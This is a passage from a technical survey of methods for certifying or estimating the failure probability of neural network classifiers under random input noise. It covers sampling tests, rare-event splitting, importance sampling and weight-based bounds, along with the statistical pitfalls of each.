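$$N = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3a}+\sqrt{2b}\big)^2}{(b-a)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha'}$$

samples, where $\alpha'$ is the error chance for that test. It then checks whether $\hat p$ falls below or above a cut-off between $a$ and $b$. The further apart the two values are, the fewer samples the test needs.

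With the settings above, the first test compares 0 with 0.1 and takes 152 samples. If none is a failure, the tool returns "Yes". Otherwise it compares 0.101 with 1, using 37 samples, and returns "No" if $\hat p$ is above the cut-off. If neither test gives an answer, the tool halves both gaps, so the next test compares 0.05 with 0.1 (2,110 samples) and the one after that 0.101 with 0.55 (96 samples). The halving continues until the gaps shrink to $\eta$, and then a last test compares $\theta$ with $\theta+\eta$ directly, which takes about 7.5 million samples. When $p$ is 0.3, Baluta and colleagues give a total of 4,246 samples to reach "No".

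Each test the tool runs is another chance for error. Baluta and colleagues therefore divide $\alpha$ equally among the largest possible number of tests, about 19 in this example. The chance of at least one error in the whole series is at most the sum of the tests' separate error chances (the union bound), so it is at most $\alpha$.

PROVERO was tested on 33 digit classifiers with up to about 90,000 hidden units and on five large photograph classifiers, including VGG16 and ResNet50, with 15 to 50 million hidden units. For each network, the tests used whichever of 100 images it classified correctly, with uniform noise drawn at eleven radii for the digits and four for the photographs. On one graphics processor, PROVERO took 30 seconds per image on average for the digit networks and finished all the photograph networks within the 2,000-second limit. It gave no answer in fewer than 5% of the digit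 cases and 2% of the photograph cases.

For comparison they ran ERAN, then a leading tool for proving strict robustness from the weights. ERAN timed out on all five photograph networks. On the digits it was inconclusive for more than half the inputs at radii above 0.05, and PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of those cases. Whenever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also returned "Yes". The comparison shows that sampling can handle networks on which a 2020 verifier timed out, but the two tools certify different properties. ERAN's "Yes" excludes every adversarial example in the ball, while PROVERO's allows up to one noisy image in 900 to be adversarial at the strictest digit setting.

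PROVERO can also test networks whose own computation is random, such as PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and certifies a radius for each image. On 25 colour photographs, with $\theta = \eta = 0.01$, PROVERO still returned "Yes" at five times PixelDP's certified radius. It took about 1,500 seconds per image because each run of PixelDP needs 25 noise draws.

Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 687 times fewer samples than direct estimation at the strictest digit setting, averaging 80,424 against 55 million. This comparison overstates the saving, because a single exact binomial test with 10,600 samples, answering "Yes" if there are at most four failures, meets the same soundness condition. For a network that almost never fails, PROVERO's formulas give eleven tests and 83,121 samples, which matches the reported median. The first ten tests use 53,557 of those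 samples and can only produce a "No". The series is therefore useful for networks whose failure rates are far above the limit, but a network that almost never fails gets its "Yes" sooner from one well-chosen test.

The guarantee also contains a small error. With $\theta = \eta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the first test takes 17 samples, and a single failure leads to "No". A network with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 should get a "Yes", but it has a 1.7% chance of at least one failure in 17 runs, so the first test alone exceeds the 1% allowed for the whole procedure. The error comes from using a version of the Chernoff bound that holds only for deviations no larger than $p$. It produces extra false alarms but does not affect the guarantee for "Yes". Exact binomial cut-offs would fix it.

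### Letting the results decide when to stop

PROVERO fixes the size of each test before running it. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, wanted to go on sampling until the answer was clear, without fixing any number in advance. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't permit this, because it covers a single look at the data after a predetermined number of samples. They use an adaptive version with the margin

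$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + b}{n}},$$

where $b$ depends on $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the estimate stays within this margin of the true value at every $n$ simultaneously, so the tester can look after each sample and stop at any time.

At 10,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.05$, this margin is about 1.8 times Hoeffding's ordinary two-sided one. Like Hoeffding's, it works poorly when failures are rare. Even with no failures, a tester would need about six million samples to support $\theta = 0.001$, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule. The method is therefore better suited to tolerances of several per cent.

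Zhang and colleagues apply it to rotation, blurring and colour changes, which can alter every pixel substantially while leaving the object recognisable. They count a run as safe only if no class probability moves by more than half the gap between the two highest. This guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label can also stay the same when the probabilities move further, so the method tends to overstate the failure probability.

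### Certificates with a margin, and curves over the noise size

A count of zero doesn't reveal whether the network came close to failing. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, by Anderson and Sojoudi, certifies a safety margin as well. The method fits a simple region, such as a ball or a half-space, around all the sampled outputs, and takes the lowest safety score anywhere in that region as the certified margin. If the fitting problem is convex, the margin holds for all but a share $\theta$ of the noise, with an error chance of at most $\alpha$, as long as

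$$n \ge \frac{2}{\theta}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + d\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable constants that describe the region. In their comparison of digit classifiers, $\theta = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ lead to 25,026 samples. In this simplest case, where a half-space leaves only one constant to fit, the certified margin is the smallest one in the sample. The reasoning behind the zero-failure rule gives the same guarantee with 11,508 samples. The general formula is more useful when someone also wants to know where the outputs lie.

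Anderson and Sojoudi compared the margins from their sampling method with those from the weight-based method of Weng and colleagues. On a network with three layers of 1,024 units and $\theta = 0.001$, the weight-based method gave the better margin at radius 0.024, 44 against 36. At radius 0.1 it gave −729, which certifies nothing, while sampling gave 31 in about two seconds. Sampling thus works much better for large noise, but it has a small chance of error. These figures are averages over ten images, and each test compares the correct label with only one randomly chosen wrong label. A positive average therefore doesn't guarantee that every image passed, or that the correct label would also beat the other eight.

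Repeating the test over a range of noise sizes also gives more information than a single pass or fail. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, raise the standard deviation of Gaussian noise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step they estimate the 95th percentile of the network's mean squared error across noise draws. They test five data sets, from 31 annual cancer death rates to 1,000 handwritten digits, and fit an S-shaped growth curve to the results. The curve shows where performance starts to deteriorate, which a test at a single noise size can miss.

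They call the remaining 5% $\alpha$, but it is a share of the noise, so it corresponds to $\theta$ here. The error is also averaged over the whole data set, so a few digits that fail under nearly all noise hardly affect it. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) studies noise inside the computation rather than in the input, and summarizes a similar curve by the noise level at the middle of the drop in accuracy. This level is useful for ranking networks, but a requirement with $\theta = 0.001$ concerns the very start of the drop.

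### What breaks the guarantee

All these bounds require independent samples from the stated distribution. Testers can easily violate this when they estimate an average failure probability over many images. Suppose a classifier always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the others, so its average failure probability is 0.01. A tester takes 30 images, adds noise to each 100 times, and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. By the zero-failure rule this would support $\theta = 0.001$, but the classifier gets this result 74% of the time, because the test contains only 30 independent images.

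The remedy is to draw a new image for every run and perturb it once. By the tower law of probability, averaging over perturbations and then over images gives the same result as averaging over image–perturbation pairs. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) bases a measure called tower robustness on this law and assesses it with a hypothesis test. Mu and Lim object that requirements are confusing when they set a tolerance for each image and then add a confidence level. Averaging removes the tolerance for each image but hides the fragile images, and a test on a finite sample still needs a significance level $\alpha$.

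Consecutive frames from a camera are not independent. *CORE-RL* treats a whole episode as one trial and requires the episodes to be independent. Anderson and Sojoudi note that their certificate also does not hold if samples are picked selectively to save time, and that it can fail if the noise in use differs from the noise in the test. They suggest a variant for cases where the true distribution is on a finite list.

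Stopping when the result looks good is just as damaging. Suppose a tester runs 2,995 images, starts again with new ones whenever a failure occurs, and reports the first series without a failure. A network with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing any one series, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. To keep the overall error probability at 5% across ten attempts, the tester has to use $\alpha = 0.005$ for each or use an adaptive bound.

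Choosing the property after seeing the data has a similar effect. If all the failures in a sample are 3s read as 8s, a tester could redefine the property to exclude that confusion and report zero failures from the same images. The new property must be tested on new samples. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies programs that recognise altered copies of images, uses one set of noise draws to find the most frequent answer and an independent set to bound its probability. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches for parts of a simulated nervous system that are sufficient for a task, and also keeps its final test data out of the search. This leaves few samples for the final test. One circuit had no failures in 32 held-out draws, which supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 9%.

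The last mistake is to test many inputs and treat each result as if it were the only one. If a tester checks 100 images at $\alpha = 0.05$ and the network is just above the limit on all of them, about five will pass by chance. PROVERO's experiments cover 36,971 combinations of network, image and radius, each with a 1% chance of error, so up to 370 wrong answers would be consistent with its guarantee.

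The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, so that the chance of even one wrong pass is at most $\alpha$. The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests, because it depends on $\alpha$ only through its logarithm. For 100 images with $\theta = 0.001$, the number of clean runs per image rises from 2,995 to 7,598. *Certified Circuits* (2026) corrects for 3,840 simultaneous decisions about network components and needs only about twice as many samples as without correction. *ApproxBrain* uses Holm's version, which divides $\alpha$ by the full number of tests only for the strongest result and by progressively smaller numbers for the rest, so it loses less power.

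The same correction applies to certifying several properties. When Anderson and Sojoudi certified a safe region with two boundaries instead of one, they halved both $\theta$ and $\alpha$ for each boundary, and the sample size per boundary rose from 581 to 1,217. Most of that increase came from halving $\theta$.

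## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Plain sampling has to find about 100 failures to estimate a failure probability to within 10%. If the digit classifier fails on one noisy image in a hundred million, so that $p = 10^{-8}$, this takes $10^{10}$ network runs, or 347 days at 3 milliseconds each. With $n$ runs, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{n\,p}},$$

so every tenfold drop in $p$ requires ten times as many runs for the same accuracy. Rare-event methods save runs by steering the samples towards failures and then correcting the estimate for the steering. Most of them also use more than the pass or fail of each run. The property function $s$ measures how close the network came to failing, and a noisy 3 that the network almost reads as an 8 is a good starting point for finding one that it does.

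### Multi-level splitting

Kahn and Harris used multi-level splitting to study particle transmission in 1951, and Webb and colleagues adapted a modern version to neural networks. The method replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Take a series of levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. An image that reaches the last level has also reached all the lower ones, so

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

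If the levels are close together, each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw $N$ noisy images, run the network on each, and rank them by $s$.
2. Set the next level so that the top fraction $\rho$ of the images reaches it, or at zero if that fraction already fails. Record the fraction at or above the level.
3. Discard the images below the level and refill the set to $N$ with random copies of the survivors.
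4. Move every copy $M$ times at random without letting it fall below the level.
5. Rank the moved images and repeat until the level is zero. The product of the recorded fractions is the estimate.

Here $\rho$ is the fraction kept at each level, not the tail share of the risk measures.

Step 4 is necessary because identical copies add no information. Each move is a Metropolis–Hastings step, which proposes a small random change and accepts or rejects it. For uniform noise, the algorithm accepts the change if the new image is inside the ball and its score reaches the level. Otherwise it keeps the old image. For other noise, it accepts a change to a less likely image only some of the time, so the images keep the right distribution. After enough moves, a copy is nearly independent of the image it came from. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size separately for each image, halving it when fewer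 than 23.4% of the proposals are accepted and raising it by 2% otherwise.

### The cost at one failure in a hundred million

With $\rho = 0.1$, a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ takes eight levels. If the $N$ images at each level were independent, each recorded fraction would have a relative variance of $(1-\rho)/(\rho N) = 9/N$. These variances add up over the levels, so the relative error of the product is about

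$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \times 9}{N}},$$

which is 10% for $N = 7{,}200$. The images have to be moved seven times, once between each pair of levels. At 250 moves per image and one network run per move, this comes to $7 \times 7{,}200 \times 250 = 12.6$ million runs, plus 7,200 for the first draw. That is about 13 million runs or ten and a half hours, compared with $10^{10}$ runs for plain sampling.

The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. At $p = 10^{-16}$, the same accuracy takes 16 levels, 14,400 images and 54 million runs, whereas plain sampling would need $10^{18}$ runs. The 10% error is an ideal figure, however, because real copies remain somewhat correlated with their originals and the calculation doesn't include the resulting error.

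The basic algorithm also never stops if the network cannot fail. It keeps finding levels slightly closer to zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore set a threshold $P_{\min}$ and return zero once the running product drops below it. The product can only fall, so a longer run would also have ended below $P_{\min}$. In one experiment they set the threshold at $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$, so a result of zero meant only that the estimate fell below this number.

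### Experiments with splitting

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network small enough for exact verification, which predicts from six input numbers whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that 172 of its 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. With $\rho = 0.1$, 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per sample, splitting found a violation for each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about 3 minutes per property, while splitting typically took 3 seconds.

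Keeping a larger fraction $\rho$ of the samples at each level reduces the variance in theory, but in their experiments $\rho = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.5$ biased the estimates for rare violations and made them much more sensitive to the number of moves. A larger $\rho$ means more levels, and so more rounds in which errors from imperfectly mixed copies can carry over. Changing the number of samples between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

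On digit images, with a network of two hidden layers of 256 units, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Small colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves. Each estimate took about twenty minutes with plain sampling, using 5 billion draws, and a few minutes with splitting. The largest network had about 2 million weights and sorted photographs into 100 classes. Memory limited the sample to 300 images at a time, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

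The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling, and 30 repetitions of splitting gave almost identical answers. This is good evidence for the larger radii. At smaller radii, where splitting is most needed, the main evidence is that the estimates stabilized as the number of moves increased. The estimates for the largest network also used only 300 images, which by the ideal formula gives a relative error of about 50% at $p = 10^{-8}$. That is tolerable if the tester only wants the order of magnitude.

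### The last-particle method

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that removes only the lowest-scoring image at each step, replaces it with a copy of one of the others, and moves the copy about 50 times. Under ideal sampling, the number of steps before every image fails follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$, where $N$ is the number of images and $p$ is the failure probability. The network passes the test if at least one image still scores below zero after $m$ steps. The Poisson distribution is used to choose $m$ so that a network at the maximum allowed failure probability would pass with probability at most $\alpha$.

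The test works with as few as two images. For a limit of $10^{-10}$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it takes 64 steps, or 3,200 network runs at 50 moves per step. Tit and colleagues report a reduction of four orders of magnitude compared with the typical settings of Webb and colleagues. Most of this reduction comes from accepting less precision. To estimate $p = 10^{-8}$ with a 10% error at 250 moves per step, the last-particle method needs about 1,850 images and 8.5 million runs, only a third fewer runs than ordinary splitting.

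Two images are enough for a test but not for a usable estimate. If the true probability is $10^{-10}$, the median estimate is $1.4 \times 10^{-14}$, about 7,000 times too low. The average over many runs is still correct, because a few very large estimates make up for the many small ones. The test allows for this spread, but as a result it often fails good networks. A network with a failure probability of $10^{-14}$, ten thousand times lower than the limit, passes only slightly more than half the time.

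Tit and colleagues compared their test with ERAN on four digit classifiers, using two images, 40 moves per step and a limit of $10^{-35}$.

| Noise radius | Images ERAN proved robust | Images that passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The test took about one second per image, and ERAN took between 6 and 9 seconds. Some of the images that only the test judged robust are robust, but ERAN's approximate method could not prove it. Others may have very rare adversarial examples. The table doesn't show how many images are in each group. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the test with a limit of $10^{-15}$ took between 1,000 and 1,550 network runs per image on average.

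An exact version of ERAN gives a clearer comparison on ACAS Xu, the steering system for unmanned aircraft, which has 45 networks. Five properties for each network make 225 cases. ERAN settled 219 of them, and the last-particle test agreed on 210. In each of the other nine, the test passed a network that ERAN had rejected, and it made the same mistake in all ten runs.

Tit and colleagues attribute this to their limit of $10^{-50}$, which they consider too high to catch these failures. That is hard to believe for networks with five inputs, because a cube-shaped failure region with probability $10^{-50}$ would measure $10^{-10}$ of the input range along each side, much finer than 32-bit numbers can resolve. More likely, the two samples never reached a larger region, or the counterexamples lie exactly on a boundary and have no volume.

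### Moves that follow the gradient

Both methods treat the network as a black box and move their samples without using gradients. With access to the weights, one can also compute the gradient of the score $s$, which gives the direction of change in the input that raises $s$ fastest. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses this gradient to move samples towards failure.

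Gradient-based moves need a smooth target, so the method replaces the hard levels with weights. An image at a distance $V(x) = \max(-s(x), 0)$ from failure has weight $e^{-\beta V(x)}$. At $\beta = 0$, all images count equally. As $\beta$ grows, only failures keep a noticeable weight. The algorithm raises $\beta$ in steps $0 = \beta_0 < \beta_1 < \dots < \beta_K = \infty$, and the failure probability is the product of the average weight changes,

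$$p = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}_{\beta_k}\Big[e^{-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)V(X)}\Big].$$

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the samples between steps. Each sample behaves like a ball that gets a random push and then rolls across a landscape in which failures lie in the valleys. An accept-or-reject step at the end corrects for errors in the calculated path. A sample can travel much further this way than by a random step without the move being rejected. A simpler version that calculates only one step of the path performed about as well in the experiments.

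The comparison counted each gradient as two network runs. For one digit image with noise of radius 0.15, the reference failure probability was $2.7 \times 10^{-16}$. The Hamiltonian method reached this value with about 10 moves per level, while splitting needed at least 500 and gave far lower estimates with few moves. For ResNet18 on an ImageNet photograph, the reference was $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$, or about one failure in 90 million noisy images, but splitting gave an estimate of zero at every setting.

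This is strong evidence that random steps can mix too slowly on large images. It is weaker evidence that the gradient-guided values are correct, because the reference for the digits came from a long run of the same Hamiltonian method. The ImageNet results also cover only one photograph for each of two networks. The method needs gradients, so it can't be used on models such as random forests. Tit and colleagues prove only that it converges as the number of samples grows.

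### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $\tilde f$, in which failures are common, and weights each one by how much less likely it was under the original density $f$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{s(X_i) \ge 0\}\,\frac{f(X_i)}{\tilde f(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \sim \tilde f .$$

If the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 1 and the network fails above 5.61, then $p = 10^{-8}$. The network fails half the time on draws from a Gaussian centred on 5.61, and about 640 such draws give an estimate of $p$ with a relative error of 10%.

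A poor choice of $\tilde f$ can ruin the estimate in high dimension, because the weight is a product over all the inputs. Suppose the original noise on each pixel is Gaussian and the sampling noise is 10% wider. With five inputs, the variation in the weights reduces the value of the sample by about 8%. With 784 pixels, about 160,000 weighted draws are worth one ordinary draw. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for this reason. Shifting the noise in one well-chosen direction avoids the problem, as in the example with one number, but the tester must first find that direction.

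Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to guide the sampling. Their method gives accurate estimates on digits and small colour photographs, but it depends on the attack succeeding and can't handle images as large as ImageNet's. Arief, Cen and colleagues instead train a second neural network as the guide. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), this made evaluating a traffic-sign classifier over 600 times more efficient. Researchers have also applied importance sampling to rare outputs of language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) searches for inputs that trigger the output, while Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights to estimate probabilities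 as low as $10^{-9}$.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a systematic search for good directions in ReLU networks, assuming Gaussian noise. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces, so it can be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which whole-number variables record which units are on. Solving this program gives the most likely failure point. The method then cuts away everything beyond a plane through that point and searches the remaining space for the next most likely failure. It repeats this until no failures are left, then samples from a mixture of Gaussians centred on the points found.

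The last search proves that no failure region is missing, which neither splitting nor an attack can do. Bai and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy then grows only polynomially as the failure threshold rises, while plain sampling needs exponentially many. But the optimisation is now the hard part. For equal noise on every pixel, the first search amounts to finding the minimum adversarial distortion, which is NP-complete. The method is therefore most useful for small networks whose strict robustness a verifier could also decide. If the verifier finds that such a network is not strictly robust, the method adds an estimate of how likely it is to fail.

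### Cheaper and newer estimators

Running splitting around thousands of separate images would take too long. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that for small perturbations the margin is a sum of many small pixel effects, so it is roughly normally distributed. If $s$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$p \approx P\big(\mathcal{N}(0,1) > -\mu/\sigma\big),$$

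and a few hundred or thousand runs are enough to estimate both numbers. They use splitting to calibrate this approximation. The calibration matters, because the formula extrapolates from ordinary images to extreme ones. At $p = 10^{-8}$ with 1,000 runs, random error alone typically changes the answer by a factor of two even if the margin is exactly normal, and a small departure from normality in the tail can change it much more.

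*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the chain of levels but replaces the property function with a score learned from examples of failures and normal inputs. On digit images, where plain sampling gave the true failure probability, its mean absolute error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of conventional splitting with tuned settings. The conventional method consistently overestimated the probability in this test but usually underestimated it in the 2023 comparison, so the direction of its error evidently depends on the score and the settings. However, SCARCE needs labelled examples of failures, which are hard to get for a network that almost never fails.

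In 2025 Zhao found no benchmark for probabilistic robustness. Every comparison above comes from researchers who proposed one of the methods compared, so none is a neutral ranking.

### How an estimate can be precise and wrong

The most dangerous error is to miss a failure region entirely. In the example with one Gaussian number, suppose the network also fails below −4.75. This region has probability $10^{-6}$, but draws centred on 5.61 practically never reach it. The tester would report a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ with an estimated error of 10%, when the true value is about a hundred times higher.

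Splitting can lead to the same mistake, less obviously. Suppose the score rises gradually towards a failure region of probability $10^{-8}$, while another failure region of probability $10^{-6}$ is surrounded by images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The surviving samples follow the gradual slope, and once the level has risen, small moves cannot cross the low scores around the larger region. Only the first draw of 7,200 images has a realistic chance of landing in that region, and the chance is 0.7%. With 30 repetitions, there is still about an 80% chance that every first draw misses it. The tester then sees 30 estimates close to $10^{-8}$ and no sign that they are too low. Arief and colleagues likewise warn that rarity can lead to serious underestimates that are hard to detect.

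Slow mixing is easier to notice, because the tester can double the number of moves and check whether the estimate changes, as Webb and colleagues did. If it changes, the original number was too small. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that the number was large enough, since samples trapped on the wrong side of a barrier may stay there even with twice as many moves. As a further check, the tester can start some samples from failures that an attack has found. If splitting returns zero around an image for which an attack succeeds, either the failures are extremely rare or the sampler has missed them.

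A flat property function causes a different problem. If a tester scores each image only as right or wrong, all the correct images tie and there is no top tenth to keep. The recorded fraction is then 1 at every level, so the running product never falls and $P_{\min}$ doesn't stop the program either. Confident classifiers can cause nearly the same problem when the score uses the final class probabilities, because many of these round to exactly 0 or 1. Using the raw scores from which those probabilities are computed usually avoids such ties.

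### What separates these estimates from a certificate

A Clopper–Pearson bound requires only independent draws. Splitting gives an estimate that is correct on average if the samples at every level have exactly the right distribution and the score varies continuously. A finite number of moves only approximates those distributions, and the size of the error is unknown for a given network. The $\alpha$ of the last-particle test is also valid only if the samples have the right distributions, so if they failed to mix, $\alpha$ does not cover the nine wrong passes on ACAS Xu.

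SCARCE comes with a high-probability lower bound on the true failure probability. For example, with 95% confidence, the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. A safety case needs an upper bound, and SCARCE's lower bound would hold even if the method had missed most of the failures. The lower bound also assumes that the estimated fraction at each level is not too high on average.

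A positive estimate from splitting proves that the network violates the property for some inputs, because the algorithm can only reach level zero by finding such inputs. Anyone can check them by running the network. Webb and colleagues therefore counted the images with an estimate of zero to get an upper bound on the share that are strictly robust. A method based on the network's weights gave a lower bound.

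For a limit of $10^{-8}$, certification by plain sampling may still be practical. The zero-failure rule requires 300 million runs at 95% confidence, which take about ten days on one graphics processor. This is only 24 times as much computation as the splitting estimate, but the network's failure rate must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. It is therefore sensible to run splitting first, and the longer test only if the estimate is far below $10^{-8}$. For a limit of $10^{-12}$, the longer test would take 285 years, so a guarantee would have to come from analyzing the network's weights.

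## Bounding the failure probability from the weights

A deductive certificate limits the failure probability $p$ by arithmetic on the network's weights instead of by sampling. The basic method cuts the input region into pieces. For each piece it computes a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce there. If the whole range violates the property, every input in the piece fails, and if none of the range does, no input fails. Otherwise the piece is undecided. Adding up the probabilities of the pieces gives

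$$P(\text{failing pieces}) \;\le\; p \;\le\; P(\text{failing pieces}) + P(\text{undecided pieces}).$$

Cutting the undecided pieces again brings the two bounds closer together.

### One unit, worked by hand

One example is a network with two inputs and a single ReLU unit, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability of a piece is its area. The network fails when its output is above 0.5.

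The first step is to cut the unit square into four quarters. In the quarter where $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 0.5$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ can be anything from 0 to 1, so this quarter is undecided. In the other three the difference never exceeds 0.5, so they are safe. The failure probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.25.

The next step cuts the undecided quarter into four squares with sides of 0.25. Where $x_1 \ge 0.75$ and $x_2 \le 0.25$, the output is at least 0.5, so every input there fails except one corner point, which has probability zero. In the diagonally opposite square, the output never exceeds 0.5, so no input fails. The other two squares have outputs from 0.25 to 0.75 and stay undecided. Each square has an area of 0.0625, so the bounds are now 0.0625 and 0.1875. The failing inputs form a right triangle with two sides of length 0.5, so the true failure probability is 0.125.

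| Round of cutting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Undecided pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.09375 | 0.15625 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.1245 | 0.1255 | 256 |

Each round halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided pieces. Reaching the last row takes about a thousand range computations.

Rare failures don't necessarily make the bound harder to compute. Suppose the same network fails only above 0.99986, which happens with probability $10^{-8}$. All the failing inputs are then in one corner of the square, and every round leaves a single undecided piece there. After twelve rounds and 48 pieces, the proved upper bound is $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The zero-failure rule would need 50 million runs without a failure to support the same bound at 95% confidence.

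The difficulty is the number of inputs. Halving every side of a piece with $n$ inputs produces $2^n$ smaller pieces, and the border between failing and safe inputs may cross a large share of them. This is manageable with two inputs, but with the digit classifier's 784 pixels, the method only works if it can decide most of the region with very few cuts.

Hidden layers cause a second problem by making the computed ranges too wide. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way of computing them, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. If two hidden units both equal $x_1$ and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Cutting the pieces further reduces this error but increases their number.

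### Two copies of the network

For their requirement on pairs of nearby inputs, Mangal and colleagues designed an algorithm that combines proof with sampling. A violation involves two runs of the network, but most program-analysis techniques deal with a single run. The algorithm therefore treats two side-by-side copies of the network as one network that takes the pair $(x, x')$ and returns both outputs.

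It then works backwards from violations of the Lipschitz condition to the pairs of inputs that could cause them. It uses abstract interpretation, which computes with simple shapes enclosing all possible values instead of with the values themselves. The result is a set of polyhedra, or regions with flat faces, that together contain every violating pair, so every pair outside them provably satisfies the condition. The polyhedra usually also contain many pairs that satisfy the condition.

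The total probability of the polyhedra would already be a proved upper bound on the chance of drawing a violating pair, though perhaps a very loose one. To get a sharper figure, the algorithm samples pairs inside each polyhedron, rejects those more than $r$ apart and checks the rest. It weights the violations by the size of the polyhedron and by the input distribution, adds up the results, and accepts the network if the total is at most $\theta$. Because of the sampling, this total is an estimate and no longer a proved bound. The algorithm takes no $\alpha$ and gives no confidence level for its answer.

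There is also a gap in the printed procedure. The requirement concerns the share of violations among close pairs, so the correct quantity is

$$\frac{P(\text{violation and close})}{P(\text{close})},$$

but no step computes the denominator or divides by it. If rejected samples count as zero, the total estimates only the numerator, which makes the test too lenient. With five uniform inputs and $r = 0.1$, where only about one pair in 4,000 is close, a network that violated the condition on a tenth of the close pairs would get a total of 0.000025 and pass at $\theta = 0.001$, although its true value is 0.1. Averaging over the accepted pairs alone would not help, because it corrects for how often the sampler draws close pairs inside each polyhedron, not for how often they occur in use. The repair is to estimate the probability of a close pair separately and divide by it.

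In 2019 Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments and wrote that they were still implementing the algorithm. In 2020 Mangal, Sarangmath, Nori and Orso published a follow-up, *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, which implements a procedure called PROLIP. The user chooses a box-shaped region of inputs. PROLIP computes a lower bound on the box's probability under a generative model of the inputs, and an upper bound on how steeply the network's output can change inside it. If the upper bound is at most $k$, every pair of inputs in the box satisfies the condition. Two independent inputs both land in a box of probability $m$ with probability $m^2$, so a single box would have to hold 99.95% of the inputs to support a figure of 99.9%. The follow-up only sketches a search for suitable boxes.

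### PROVEN's linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid much of the looseness of intervals by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the one-unit network, $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, and over that range

$$z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{z+1}{2}.$$

The output can exceed 0.5 only if the upper line does, which requires $z > 0$ and has probability 0.5. The output must exceed 0.5 if the lower line does, which has probability 0.125. So a single computation without any cutting shows that the probability of the output exceeding 0.5 is between 0.125 and 0.5.

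PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, does this for deep networks. It replaces each unit that could be either on or off by two such lines and carries them through the layers, until it has a linear function $a \cdot x + b$ that never exceeds the margin of the correct label over a rival. If each pixel of the image $x_0$ receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the failure probability is at most

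$$P(a \cdot X + b \le 0) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a \cdot x_0 + b}{\sigma\,\|a\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The lines hold only for inputs in a bounded region, so the small probability of noise outside that region has to be added.

This takes a few hundredths of a second, but the lines get looser with every layer. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, re-implemented PROVEN, whose code is not public, and tested it on digit classifiers with 256 units per layer. It settled 70% of the cases for networks with two hidden layers and 17% for networks with ten. PROVEN cannot tighten an inconclusive bound, but cutting can be used to do so.

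### Cutting the inputs

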